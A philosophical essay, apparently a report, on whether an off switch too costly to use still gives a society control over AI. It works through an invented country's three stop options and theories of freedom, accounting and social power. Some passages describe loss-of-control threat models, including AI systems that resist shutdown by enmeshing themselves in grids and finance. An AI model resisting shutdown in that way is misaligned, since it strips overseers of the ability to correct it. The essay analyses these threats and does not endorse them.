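# Does a Power Too Costly to Use Still Count as Control?

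## The problem of an off switch nobody can afford to use

Control over a technology usually includes the power to stop it. Stopping most machines does little harm. A factory owner who halts a press, for example, loses a few hours of work. Stopping a power grid or a payment network does far more harm because essential services depend on it, and they may come to depend on AI systems in the same way. A society could then have a working off switch for its AI but be unable to use it without wrecking its economy or killing people. It is unclear whether that society would still control its AI.

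In an invented country, banks use AI to clear payments, the grid operator uses it to decide which power stations run each minute, and hospitals use it to allot beds, staff and drugs. The government has three ways of stopping these systems. A supplier stop cuts off one company's AI, and its customers move to competitors. This costs 0.1 percent of a year's national output, or about nine hours' worth. A sector stop removes AI from one sector, such as payments, and staff go back to slower methods. This costs 2 percent, or about a week of output. A general stop switches off all the AI systems at once and costs 25 percent, or three months of output. It also interrupts power and hospital care at the same time, so some patients die.

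These figures are invented for illustration, and all that matters is that they are far apart. Suppose also that all three stops work, that the government has the legal authority to order any of them, and that everybody knows both facts.

### Capacity, exercise and cost

A steering capacity is a group's ability to change the course of a system it depends on, including the ability to stop that system. Exercising the capacity means using it, for instance by switching off the AI that clears payments. A capacity that exists but isn't being used is latent. People don't lose a capacity just because it is latent. A driver on an empty road still has brakes without touching them, and the government might leave the supplier stop alone for ten years because no supplier gives it cause to act. The difficult case is a capacity that stays latent because using it would do too much harm.

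That price is the cost of exercise, or K. It is everything lost by using the capacity, compared with leaving it unused, without subtracting the harm it was used to stop. Because of the comparison, K excludes losses that would have happened anyway. Suppose the government orders the sector stop in a year when a recession would have cut output by 1 percent. If output falls by 3 percent, K is 2 percent. The harm is left out so that the cost of a stop can be worked out before asking whether the stop is worth it. Suppose the payments AI is faulty and destroys 3 percent of output a year, and the sector stop ends this. The country comes out 1 percent ahead, but K is still 2 percent.

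K includes lives and health as well as money. The percentages above cover only output, so the 25 percent excludes the deaths that follow a general stop. Whether those deaths affect control in the same way as lost output is a separate question.

K can change even if the switch stays the same. It depends on how much of the country's AI is embedded AI, meaning AI that other essential services need in order to run. It also depends on fallbacks, which are ways of delivering an essential service without the AI system that normally supports it. For example, K for the sector stop rises if the banks let go of the clerks who can settle accounts by hand.

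A prohibitive cost is a K so high that the holder of the capacity would not, or could not reasonably, accept it. The first condition is a prediction about what a particular government will do, and the second is a judgement about whether its refusal is reasonable. A timid government might refuse to lose 2 percent even with excellent reason to stop, which would meet the first condition but not the second. How high K must be may also depend on the harm at stake, since losing a quarter of a year's output would be absurd as a way to fix billing errors but well worth it to prevent a massacre. This report leaves the level open for now.

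### Switches that fail, AI that resists, people who disagree

Much of the worry about off switches concerns switches that do not work. In *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett (2026) describes how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development. AI chips might spread until the authorities cannot find them. A model that took tens of thousands of chips to train can run on a few, and the files of the leading open models come to roughly one terabyte, so no state could prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. Governments may then have no working off switch. Barnett lists society's dependence on AI separately, under political feasibility, and rates it as difficult to reverse, whereas he rates the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as "almost impossible" to reverse. He also describes a stop much like the one at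 issue here, in which states, as a last resort, power off their chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm it. They would lose the economic benefits of running AI at all, which would make restraint much more expensive but still feasible.

Another worry is that the AI itself will resist. A system may do better at its task if nobody can shut it down, which could give it a reason to interfere with the switch. It could also leave the switch intact and resist by raising K. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, a paper by the AI-safety researcher Dan Hendrycks quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), describes especially savvy agents that would enmesh themselves in power grids, financial systems and people's personal lives, making humans less able to deactivate them. Nothing like this has happened in the invented country. Banks and hospitals there adopted AI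 because it did the work well, and removing it would cost just as much if no system resisted.

Disagreement among the people who hold the switch is another problem. *Can we just pull the plug?*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that the most powerful models run in corporate datacentres, and that it is hard to get a company to shut down a source of its own revenue. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies a safety engineering method to AI, has a category for controllers who recognise that they should take a system offline but are unwilling to because they depend on it, whether economically, operationally, politically or psychologically. K should include an interruption to critical services, which is a loss to the country, but not the reputation an official has staked on an AI project, which makes the official slow to admit a fault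 and so hinders a good decision about the loss.

One way to tell cost from disagreement is to imagine that every company, ministry and voter in the country wants the general stop. The 25 percent cost would remain even though nobody disagreed. In practice, cost and disagreement reinforce each other, because the losses that make up K fall on particular people, who then have a reason to oppose the stop.

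### From Butler to "irreversible entanglement"

The idea is much older than computers. On 13 June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler, headed *Darwin Among the Machines* and signed "Cellarius". Butler proposed that people immediately destroy every machine. He anticipated the objection that this was impossible "under the present condition of human affairs", and answered that, if so, human servitude had already begun.

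Somebody who calls the destruction of all machinery impossible probably means that it would do too much harm. Butler goes straight from that harm to the conclusion that the machines are beyond human power to destroy. He then adds that people are "absolutely acquiescent" in their bondage, which sounds more like a choice than an incapacity. The dispute about off switches that would do too much harm to use is largely about whether the step from "too harmful" to "impossible" is fair.

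Butler recalled in the preface to the revised edition of *Erewhon* that the letter was the first part of the novel he wrote. In the book, published in 1872, it grew into the chapters called "The Book of the Machines", a treatise that persuades the people of an imaginary country to give up most of their machinery. Its writer concedes that people without any tools, or the knowledge to make new ones, would die out within weeks, so he asks readers to destroy only what they can spare. After years of wrangling, the Erewhonians agree to destroy everything invented in the previous 271 years. In this report's terms, they find the general stop prohibitive and look for a smaller one.

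The best-known modern version was written by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people and wounded many others. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), a Wired magazine essay by a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, reproduced the long passage, which Joy had found in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and, in his view, criminally insane, but he saw some merit in the passage's reasoning and felt he had to confront it.

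Kaczynski supposes that people drift into depending on machines, rather than handing them power or having it seized. People let machines decide more and more because the results are better, until the decisions that keep society running are too complex for any human to make intelligently. The machines are then "in effective control", and people cannot simply turn them off, because "turning them off would amount to suicide".

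Kaczynski claims both that nobody would understand the decisions well enough to take them over and that stopping would be ruinous. A country could fit one claim without the other. Grid engineers might understand every choice their AI makes and still be too few and too slow to replace it, in which case only the claim about ruin holds. Kaczynski also picks the most extreme consequence. If a stop would kill everyone, it hardly matters in practice whether people "could" order it, so his conclusion is easy to reach. Most of the population in the invented country would survive a general stop, though it would be a disaster. Agreeing with Kaczynski about suicide does not settle what to say about 25 percent, and still less about 2 percent.

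A bank has the same property when it is "too big to fail", meaning that its collapse would do heavy collateral damage to other things people value. Supply chains, telecommunications and energy production share this feature to varying degrees. All of these are very hard to shut down, even though none of them plans or resists anything.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) brought the idea into the policy debate as "irreversible entanglement" in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on AI and national security. In their account, firms that refuse to let AI guide their decisions fall behind competitors that accept it. AI-managed operations then set a pace that only more AI can match, and people gradually lose the skills they would need to take command again. Eventually nobody can separate essential infrastructure and markets from AI without risking collapse, and the off switch becomes "more and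 more prohibitive" to press. Armed forces end up in the same position, since a military that gave up its AI would be outmatched. Hendrycks and colleagues class this as a loss of control that arises structurally, through many small and apparently sensible decisions.

They compare entangled AI with power grids, "which cannot be shut off without immense costs". The comparison shows well how dependence builds up, but it doesn't fit easily with their conclusion. Few people would say that a country has lost control of its power grid merely because a national blackout would be ruinous. The operators can still isolate a line, take a plant out of service or change the rules for the next one. If entangled AI is out of control and the grid is not, something besides the damage from a full shutdown must explain the difference. It might be the loss of skills, or the lack of smaller, less damaging shutdowns.

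### What turns on the answer

Suppose that the hospitals in the invented country abandon their last procedures for working on paper, so that using the general stop would do much more harm. No AI system has changed or disobeyed anyone, and every switch works as it did the day before. If the harm a switch would do affects how much control it gives, the country may have lost some of its control that day, conceivably all of it. Otherwise, the country has become more vulnerable but has as much control as before. The question is therefore whether a society can lose control of its AI while every switch still works.

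The answer affects what a government ought to check and what it can be blamed for. Someone who thinks a working switch is enough will test switches, while someone who thinks cost matters will also want an estimate of K and will treat the closing of a fallback as a change in who is in control. A government that controls its AI is answerable for any harm it could have stopped and did not. One that has lost control can plead that it had "no practical choice", in Kaczynski's phrase, which would be a convenient excuse if it had allowed the dependence to grow.

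Existing writing does not settle whether an off switch that is too costly to use still counts as control. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that even long discussions of loss of control do not first establish what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This helps, but in the invented country the verdict then depends on the goal, because "all AI off by midnight" is attainable but "all AI off by midnight and every ward open" is not. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, list human dependence among the reasons an off switch may not be sufficient. They argue that people can be technically able to stop a system but under strong pressure not to, so that their effective control weakens while their formal authority remains. Saying that control "weakens" assumes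 it is a matter of degree, which is inconsistent with some of the proposed answers.

On the possibility view, a capacity counts as control if its holder would succeed by trying, whatever the cost, so the invented country controls its AI through all three stops. On the threshold view, a capacity stops counting as control once its cost passes a set level. If that level were 10 percent of a year's output, the supplier and sector stops would count, but the general stop would not. On a graded account, control falls as the cost of using the capacity rises, so the country has almost full control over any one supplier, somewhat less over a sector, and much less over its AI as a whole.

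## Two yes-or-no answers: cost never matters, or it matters past a limit

A swimmer who stays on the beach can still swim across the bay, because she would get across if she tried. The possibility view rests on this ordinary idea of what people can do. The argument for it runs as follows:

1. A group has the power to do something if it would succeed on trying.
2. The cost of exercise, K, affects whether the group tries. It does not affect whether the group would succeed.
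3. So K takes away none of the group's power, however high it is.
4. Control over a system is the power to change its course, including the power to stop it. So K takes away none of the group's control.

By this argument, the government of the invented country controls its AI completely, because every system would shut down if the government ordered the general stop.

Step 1 should require reliable success, because someone who opens a safe with one lucky spin of the dial did not have the power to open it. Some people would succeed if they tried but can't bring themselves to try, like a man terrified of heights at the foot of an easy ladder. A government might be similarly unable to give an order that would kill patients, but this kind of moral incapacity raises its own problems, and the argument is easier to judge without it.

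The argument depends mostly on step 2, which is clearly true of losses that come after the switch has worked. If K for the general stop doubled overnight from 25 to 50 percent, the same order would turn off the same machines. But a government acts through other people, and the attempt can fail if a high K leads them to disobey. Technicians at the grid company might refuse an order that would cut the power to a ward where their parents are patients. A high K can also end a stop too early. If engineers need a month to repair the AI, ministers must decide every morning to keep it off while the losses grow, and they might give in on the fourth day.

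A defender of the possibility view can accept this. If the technicians would refuse or the ministers would give in, the government's attempt would fail, so by step 1 it lacks the power. The problem doesn't arise in the invented country, because we stipulate that all three stops work there. In a real country, a very high K is a reason to doubt that the switch would work at all, so the argument becomes partly one about political feasibility.

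The view is attractive in practice because a government can check its control by testing its switches, without agreeing on how much loss is too much. Timid ministers also cannot use a high K as an excuse.

### What a penalty does to freedom

Political philosophers have long argued about a very similar step in the theory of negative freedom, with penalties in place of K. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* says that theorists of negative freedom are mainly interested in interference from outside, while theorists of positive freedom pay more attention to internal factors that affect whether people act autonomously.

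Garnett (2022), in *Prevention, Coercion, and Two Concepts of Negative Liberty*, starts from Thomas Hobbes, who defined liberty as the absence of external impediments to motion. Because fear is not external, Hobbes concluded that people who obey the law for fear of punishment are still at liberty to break it. Hillel Steiner, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer have developed this view into a modern theory, in which a person's freedom depends on the range of bodily movements that nothing physically prevents. Kramer holds that a person is free to do something if and only if he is unprevented from doing it.

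A mugger threatens to stab you unless you hand over your wallet. Nothing physically stops you from keeping it, though you will get stabbed if you do. If the theory is right about muggers, it seems to apply to K as well, since the prospect of a ruined economy doesn't physically stop the minister from acting either.

The three philosophers disagree about the mugging, however. Steiner holds that neither threats nor offers reduce anybody's liberty. In *Individual Liberty*, he also argues that preventing an action can reduce people's liberty even if they don't want to perform it. If only desired actions counted, people could make themselves freer just by wanting less. His argument fits the possibility view well. A high K may leave a government with no wish to stop its AI, but on Steiner's reasoning, that doesn't affect what the government is free to do.

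Carter and Kramer accept that you remain free to keep the wallet, but they think the mugger has reduced your freedom by removing a combination of options, keeping the wallet and staying unhurt. Garnett explains the idea with a trip to the park and a trip to the beach. You may be free to make either trip today but not both, because the two places lie far apart in opposite directions.

A count of combinations in the invented country shows how this works. The government can have its AI on or off, and each of three services (payments, power and hospitals) running or closed. If every service has a fallback, all 16 combinations are possible. If only the hospitals have lost their fallback, the government can no longer turn the AI off and keep the hospitals running, which leaves 12. If no service can run without AI, turning the AI off closes all three, which leaves nine combinations: eight with the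 AI on and one with it off. The government can turn the AI off in every case, but as fallbacks are lost, it has fewer choices about which services to keep running when it does. The count is crude, since it gives a day without card payments the same weight as a day without hospitals, but the direction of the change is right.

So Steiner supports the whole possibility view, while Carter and Kramer support only part of it. They would agree that the general stop remains possible at any K, but not that the government is as free as before. If control is more like overall freedom than like the freedom to do one particular thing, their theory counts against the conclusion in step 4.

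Freedom and control also differ in which obstacles count. Many theorists of negative freedom count only obstacles that other people create, because they think of freedom as a relation between people. The banks that let their clerks go did not threaten or prevent anyone. Control can be lost without anyone causing it, as when a pilot loses control of an aircraft in an ice storm, so a cost can matter to control even if no enemy imposes it.

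Garnett himself thinks that an account of freedom based only on prevention is incomplete. He borrows the philosopher Charles Taylor's distinction between an "opportunity concept", which applies to people because of what is open to them, and an "exercise concept", which applies because of what they actually do. Negative freedom is an opportunity concept, and the possibility view treats control as one too. That seems partly right, since a driver on an empty road still has brakes. But Garnett points out that an enslaved person who acts under coercion most of the time plainly lacks a good deal of freedom, and a theory that could not explain this would separate freedom too much from how people actually live. A theory of control can have the same problem if it counts people as controlling something they never dare to correct.

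### The subjects of a tyrant

The oldest example of such people is a nation under a tyrant. In the *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, written in about 1548, Étienne de La Boétie asked why whole nations put up with one man who has no power except what they give him. "Resolve to serve no more, and you are at once freed," he wrote. He argued that they need not attack the tyrant, because if they merely stop supporting him he will fall like a great statue that has lost its pedestal.

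If La Boétie is right about this, the nation would bring the tyranny down if it tried. On the possibility view, it therefore has the power to do so, and by step 4 it controls the tyranny. Since hardly any regime could survive if nobody obeyed it, the view has the awkward consequence that almost every oppressed population in history controlled its oppressors.

La Boétie did not draw this conclusion, and his version of the case avoids the problem. He assumed that refusal was free, and wrote that if liberty cost the people anything he "should not urge action" to recover it. He also excepted nations held down by force, such as Athens under the Thirty Tyrants. All accounts of control give the same answer when K is zero. They differ when K is above zero, and it is usually high, since the first people to disobey a tyrant tend to be killed for it. La Boétie recognised that some subjects have a good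 deal to lose. Later in the essay, in a passage on what he calls "the mainspring and the secret of domination", he traces the regime's support to the many people who profit from it.

The example also mixes cost with coordination. No single subject can end the tyranny, and a million subjects who cannot communicate may not have any joint power to end it either. It is hard to say what it would mean for them to "try". A fairer test of the possibility view would be a resistance movement that can call a general strike at any time, knowing that everybody will join and that the regime will fall, but only after killing one person in ten. The possibility view implies that these people control their government. Most of us would say that they could overthrow it with a terrible loss of life, which is different from controlling it.

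A defender could accept the verdict and say that the people have control but are not using it. But then the concept stops being useful, because voters who can dismiss a government at the next election and strikers who can dismiss one only by losing a tenth of the population would have the same degree of control. Anyone who wants to know how well a population can correct its rulers would have to ask a further question, and the answer would mostly concern K.

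A more promising reply is that ending something is different from controlling it. The strikers can destroy the regime, but they can't make it lower the bread tax. This reply gives a better verdict without mentioning cost, but it still depends on cost. The strike is useless for changing the tax only because it is so costly. If it cost nothing, the people could bring down one government after another until one lowered the tax.

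### An accounting rule with a limit

Accountants already use a rule like the one the threshold view proposes, under which a power that costs too much to use does not count as control. A company that controls others has to publish a single set of accounts for the whole group, so its accountants need to know which companies it controls. They cannot always tell by counting votes, because an investor may hold a right that would be very expensive to use.

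The international rule is in the IFRS Foundation's *International Financial Reporting Standard 10 Consolidated Financial Statements* (IFRS 10, 2011). An investor controls a company if it has power over the company, gains or loses according to how the company performs, and can use its power to affect those gains and losses. Power comes from rights that give the investor "the current ability to direct" the activities that matter most to the company's results. Only "substantive" rights count. Under paragraph B22, which bears directly on off switches, a right is substantive only if the holder has "the practical ability to exercise that right."

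Paragraph B23 lists barriers, "economic or otherwise", that can defeat this practical ability, including "financial penalties and incentives that would prevent (or deter) the holder" from using the right. A penalty that only deters leaves the act possible, so Steiner would say that the investor is as free as ever to use its right, but under IFRS 10 the investor may have no power.

Another barrier on the list arises when investors have the right to dismiss a company's manager but cannot find anyone else willing or able to provide the manager's specialised services. An accountant could then conclude that the right is not substantive. A government has much the same problem with embedded AI if it may switch off the AI running its grid but has nobody to run the grid by hand. A replacement manager would make the investors' right usable, and a fallback would do the same for the government's switch.

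Paragraph B24 also requires that a right be usable when decisions need to be made. In one worked example, a majority shareholder who has to wait 30 days for a special meeting still has power, because no one else can change the company's policies sooner. In another, an investor who has contracted to buy a majority of the shares in six months does not have power yet, because the existing shareholders can change the policies before then. By analogy, a government that would need six months to train clerks before it could safely stop the payments AI does not have a usable power to stop it when a fault must be fixed this week.

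An investor can have power without using its rights. In another worked example, an investor has 40 percent of the votes and a contractual right to appoint, remove and set the pay of the managers. Accountants must disregard whether the investor has ever used the right and how likely it is to do so. Paragraph B23 counts terms that make a right unlikely to be used as a barrier, but the two passages are consistent if what matters is why use is unlikely. The investor may leave the managers alone because they are doing well, or because dismissing them would ruin it. Only the threat of ruin casts doubt on its power. A defender of the threshold view can likewise say that ministers have a latent capacity to stop an AI system if it works well and they see no reason to stop it, but have lost control if they see an excellent reason and cannot face the consequences.

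IFRS 10 is an imperfect match for the problem, because some rights fail to give power for reasons unrelated to cost. A bank may have the right to seize a company's assets if the company doesn't repay a loan. This is a "protective right", which guards the bank's interests in exceptional circumstances without letting it direct the company, and a holder with only protective rights does not have power. A general stop on AI, kept for emergencies, is similar. It might fall short of control even if it cost little, because a government that can only end a system is not directing it. A reader who feels that the general stop is not really control may be responding partly to this and only partly to the 25 percent.

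### Where the line falls, and why it moves

The obvious objection to any threshold is that nobody can say where it lies. IFRS 10 has no figure for how large a penalty must be. Under paragraph B23, deciding whether a right is substantive "requires judgement", and accountants must consider all the facts and circumstances. In the invented country, it is hard to see why the line should be at 10 percent of a year's output rather than 8 or 15.

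It is also unclear whose attitude to the loss should set the limit. If a loss is prohibitive whenever the holder would refuse to accept it, a government could keep control at a loss of 25 percent just because it is reckless or indifferent to suffering, while a timid one would lose control at 2 percent. If a loss is instead prohibitive when the holder could not reasonably accept it, this problem disappears, but people must agree about what is reasonable before they can agree about who has control.

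Even with an agreed limit, small changes can have implausibly large effects. Suppose the limit is 10 percent, and K for the general stop rises from 9.99 to 10.01 percent because a few more clerks have retired. The difference is less than two hours' output. It seems absurd that the government could control all the country's AI in the morning and none of it by evening because of those clerks. Dependence on AI is likely to grow through many changes of about this size, and no single one looks like the moment when a country loses control.

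The most serious difficulty is that the limit depends on how much harm the stop would prevent. A natural rule is that K is prohibitive when it exceeds that harm. Suppose the damage that the AI in the invented country will do if nobody stops it rises from 5 percent of output to 40, while K stays at 25 percent. Under this rule, the government lacked control at 5 percent because the general stop was too expensive, and it regains control at 40 percent only because its AI has become more dangerous.

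Fixing the threshold regardless of the stakes does not help. If it stays at 10 percent, a government that would otherwise lose 40 percent may sensibly order the general stop, accept a loss of 25 percent and shut down every system as planned. Under the fixed threshold, it did not control the AI that it had deliberately shut down. IFRS 10 avoids a result like this because under paragraph B23 accountants consider whether the holder would benefit from using the right as well as what it would have to pay.

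One reply from defenders of the threshold view is that vague concepts are still useful. Nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, but plenty of men are bald. In the invented country, a line drawn anywhere between 2 and 25 percent gives the same verdict on all three stops. The exact position only matters when a stop lies close to the line. That won't always be so if K rises slowly, but it may be so for long periods.

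A better reply is that law and accounting require a yes-or-no answer. A company has to decide whether to include another company in its group accounts, and its accountants can't use "to some extent" as an answer. For a similar reason, most legal systems treat people as adults from a certain birthday, even though people mature gradually. Lawmakers could reasonably have chosen another birthday, but it still makes sense to have a line. A regulator who must decide which operators have to keep a manual fallback could likewise set a figure for K.

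This reply works, but it changes what the threshold view is about. The birthday is a rule for deciding how to treat people, while the maturity behind it develops gradually. If a limit on K is a rule of that kind, officials use it to decide when to treat a capacity as control, and they might want different limits for different purposes. A court deciding whether to blame a minister might accept a cost as an excuse only if it was enormous, whereas a regulator deciding whom to inspect might set a much lower limit. The threshold view is then quite defensible as a way of making rules, but it no longer competes with an account of what control is, and control itself could still fade gradually.

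A defender can also reply to the moving line by saying that the invented government never gains or loses control as such. It always has control over its AI with respect to disasters that would do more than 25 percent damage, and never with respect to smaller harms. This removes the paradox, because the AI getting worse does not change which harms the stop is good for. But it also replaces one yes-or-no answer with a separate answer for each size of harm. Together, those answers describe something that varies continuously with K. The economist John Harsanyi built cost directly into the measurement of power.

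### Able to stop, forced to continue

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen discussed a parallel dispute in *The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom* (1983) and related essays. Defenders of capitalism say workers are free to sell their labour, while Marxists say workers are forced to sell it. Cohen argued that both claims are true, though each side tends to think the other must be wrong.

Cohen argues that you cannot force a man in solitary confinement to take a job in a factory, because he isn't free to take one. People can be forced to do only what they are free to do. So if workers are forced to sell their labour, they must also be free to sell it. Cohen found the same thought in Marx. A note in *G. A. Cohen's Vision of Socialism* gives the passage, in which Marx remarks that the labourer is free to sell his labour power for just as long as he is forced to sell it. According to the next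 note, if being forced is a kind of unfreedom, then some kinds of unfreedom require freedom.

On Cohen's account, people are forced to do something when they have no reasonable or acceptable alternative, even if they have other alternatives. A worker who could beg or go hungry instead is still forced to work. Nobody has to do the forcing, because circumstances can leave a person without a decent alternative just as a gunman can. The account therefore suits embedded AI, where the pressure comes from how banks and hospitals have organised themselves.

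A society can therefore be able to switch its AI off and yet be forced to keep it running. In the invented country, the general stop would work if the government ordered it, but the government's only acceptable option is not to order it, at least while the harm from the AI is modest. The government is also able to use the supplier stop, and nothing forces it to hold back.

Cohen's argument shows only that people are free to do what they are forced to do, so it does not support the possibility view. The government is forced to keep its AI running, so it is free to keep it running, but the possibility view requires that it also be free to stop it. Cohen thought that force takes away exactly this freedom. In *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality* (1995), he applied the point to the right not to work for anyone. Everybody in a capitalist society has that right in law, but most people cannot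 live without working for somebody, so their rights are "not matched by corresponding effective powers". He would probably have said the same of the legal authority to order a ruinous stop.

Cohen also noticed that each member of a group may be able to do something that the group can't do together. Ten people are in a cave with one key, and as soon as one of them leaves, the door locks for good. Each is free to leave if the others stay, but they aren't free to leave as a group. Costs can behave in a similar way. If twenty companies supply AI to the invented country, the government can stop any one of them for 0.1 percent of output, because its customers move to the other nineteen. Twenty such stops spread over many years would cost 2 percent in total, but twenty on the same day amount to the general stop and cost 25 percent. Officials who had tested and priced each stop separately, and found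 every one affordable, could still be badly wrong about the cost of stopping all the suppliers at once.

Cohen's distinction settles only part of the dispute. Butler inferred from the harm of destroying the machines that people could not destroy them. The distinction shows that this inference is invalid, because people can be forced to keep something they are able to destroy. It also shows that having a working switch does not answer the complaint that the country is forced to go on.

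Cohen's account does not show which of these facts the word "control" should stand for. Those who hold the possibility view will define control as the ability to stop, while those who hold the threshold view will define it as the ability to stop without being forced to continue. People must also still draw a line between acceptable and unacceptable alternatives, and a 25 percent loss may or may not be acceptable, depending on the harm it would prevent. To this extent Cohen restates the dispute, though more clearly, by separating a question that engineers can answer by testing from one that requires a judgement about losses.

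It is also useful for assigning blame. A government that was able to stop its AI, but was forced to keep it running, cannot say that the harm was outside its control, though it can say that it had a good excuse for not acting. The excuse covers only the ministers' decision on the day. If they had earlier allowed the hospitals to give up working on paper, they helped to create the situation that later forced them, and they are answerable for the earlier choice even if they had no acceptable alternative by the end.

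## Control as a matter of degree

Two countries might each be able to switch off all their AI at once, but one would lose a week's output by doing so and the other three months'. On a graded account, the first country has more control. Scholars of social power argued in the 1960s about whether a measure of power should include what its holder must give up to use it, and their debate helps clarify what "more" means here.

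### What power costs its holder

In *The Concept of Power*, the political scientist Robert Dahl (1957) proposed a way to compare how much power people have, which could rank US senators, for example, by their power over laws on foreign policy and tax. His intuitive idea was that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. He measured this as the chance that B does the thing when A acts minus the chance that B does it when A doesn't act. If a senator's request raises the chance of a colleague's yes vote from 30 to 70 percent, the senator's power over that vote is 0.4.

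All three stops in the invented country get the top score on Dahl's measure. If the government orders the general stop, the AI certainly goes off, and if it doesn't, the AI certainly stays on, so the score is 1 minus 0, or 1. The supplier stop also scores 1, although it costs 1/250 as much. Dahl's measure allows for degrees of control, but cost makes no difference to the score, just as it makes no difference on the possibility view.

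Harsanyi (1962), in *Measurement of social power, opportunity costs, and the theory of two‐person bargaining games*, argued that an adequate measure of power must include both sides' opportunity costs, meaning what each gives up by choosing one course over another. The "costs" of A's power over B are what A gives up to acquire or use it. Its "strength" is what B would lose by refusing, since that determines how much reason B has to comply.

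Suppose a mayor wants a landlord to repair a dangerous staircase, and the landlord faces a fine of $50,000 if he refuses. The mayor spends $5,000 on inspectors and lawyers to get the repair done. In the next city, where the courts are slow, the mayor spends $200,000 to get the same repair under threat of the same fine. If both were certain to succeed, Dahl's measure would rank the two mayors equally. In Harsanyi's terms, their power is equally strong, but the second mayor's costs 40 times as much.

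K is close to Harsanyi's "costs", but Harsanyi includes the cost of acquiring power, whereas K covers only the cost of using it. If the invented country pays clerks every year to stay in practice at settling accounts by hand, that practice keeps K low, but their wages aren't part of K. Harsanyi also counts only the holder's losses, while K counts everyone's. These losses are the same if the whole society holds the switch, but not if a ministry holds it and the public suffers the losses.

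A defender of the possibility view will ask why a measure of power should include cost, which seems to affect only whether the holder will use that power. *Power and Social Exchange* (Baldwin 1978) cites Harsanyi's remark that social scientists use the concept of power largely to describe the options open to A, the power holder. Part of the answer, then, is that a description of those options is poor if it omits their costs.

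Baldwin also asks whether a person would be willing to work eight hours a day on an assembly line. Nobody can answer without knowing the wage. Few professors would accept three dollars an hour, and few would refuse a million, so he thinks it is a mistake to divide people into the willing and the unwilling. Although his example concerns willingness and the possibility view concerns ability, power over people mostly consists in changing what they are willing to do, so what A can get from them depends on what A can offer. The grid technicians who might refuse to cut off a hospital ward are an example.

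Following the sociologists Talcott Parsons and Neil Smelser, Baldwin suggests that an economist's supply and demand schedules describe a kind of power relationship. A supply schedule lists how much sellers will offer at each price. Harsanyi's costs fit a similar schedule, which lists what the holder of a power can bring about at each cost. The invented government can stop nothing at a cost below 0.1 percent of output, a supplier from 0.1 percent, a sector from 2 percent, and everything from 25 percent.

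Scholars have disagreed about how much Harsanyi's addition matters. Rausser and Swinnen (2011), in *The Harsanyi Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, credit him with clearing up much of the ambiguity in the theory of social power. Riker (1964), in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, compared five formal definitions of power, including Dahl's, found at least four distinct meanings among them, and doubted that any single definition could unite them. He discussed Harsanyi in a footnote because he thought that adding opportunity costs did not affect the basic theory. A defender of the possibility view could similarly argue that K is worth recording alongside a government's control but isn't part of it.

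### The power of whoever runs the system

So far, dependence on AI has mattered because it makes a stop more expensive. It can also give power to the companies that supply the AI. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, argued that power is a property of a relation between people or groups, so that it means little to call somebody powerful without saying over whom. He defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and proposed that it equals B's dependence on A:

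P(A over B) = D(B on A)

B's dependence on A rises with how much B wants something A can provide or withhold, and falls with how easily B can get it elsewhere. Someone building a house depends on a lender more if they badly want the house, and less if other lenders would also lend them the money. Emerson adds that the cost of the alternatives matters too, so another lender with ruinous terms does little to reduce the builder's dependence.

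In the invented country, any one of the twenty AI suppliers could threaten to withdraw its service unless the government cut its taxes. The threat would be weak because the supplier's customers could easily move to the other nineteen. If a single company ran all the AI, its withdrawal would do the same damage as the general stop, and the government might well agree to the tax cut. In Harsanyi's terms, the 25 percent loss would then be both the cost of the government's power over the AI and the strength of the company's power over the government.

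The company would have this power even if it never made a demand. Emerson treats power as a potential that exists even when nobody is using it, just as a steering capacity can be latent. But only people who could make demands hold this power. If the hospitals ran a freely available model on their own computers, nobody could threaten to withdraw it, yet the general stop might still cost 25 percent. K can therefore be high even when no supplier has power, and a country that gets rid of a grasping supplier may find its own off switch as expensive to use as before.

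A high K may not always show that somebody else has power. As Baldwin reports, the political scientist Jack Nagel once argued that if A has to reward, threaten or monitor B to get its way, B's reluctance has changed A's behaviour, so B has some power over A. Nagel later qualified the idea, because effects of this kind need not come from anything the weaker party wants. The qualification fits embedded AI. The patients who would die in a general stop raise K without trying to influence anyone, and it would be odd to call this their power over the government.

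Dependence usually runs in both directions. A supplier that sells mostly to public hospitals needs the government's money, so each has some power over the other. Emerson defines the stronger party's advantage as the difference between the two powers. He does not think equal powers cancel out, since each party can still exert a good deal of control over the other.

He lists four ways for the weaker party to reduce its disadvantage. It can want less of what the stronger party provides, find alternatives, make the stronger party want more of what it offers, or leave the stronger party with fewer alternatives. The invented government could lower K by no longer using AI where it adds little, or by building fallbacks. It could also become a more valuable customer, or join other governments so that the supplier had nowhere else to sell. Those last two steps would weaken the supplier's position,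 but the general stop would still cost 25 percent.

Emerson distinguishes all four from "cost reduction", in which the weaker party changes its values so that giving in hurts less. People might come to see the AI's billing errors as normal and stop complaining. Life would be more peaceful, but they would depend on the AI as much as before, and its owners could make new demands.

### Price, reach and odds

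Goldman (1972), in *Toward a theory of social power*, complained that philosophers and social scientists still had no comprehensive framework for questions about power, such as how far a "power elite" dominates a country and how equality of power is related to justice. A yes-or-no concept of power cannot answer these questions, because they concern how much power people have. There are at least three ways to include cost when measuring that amount.

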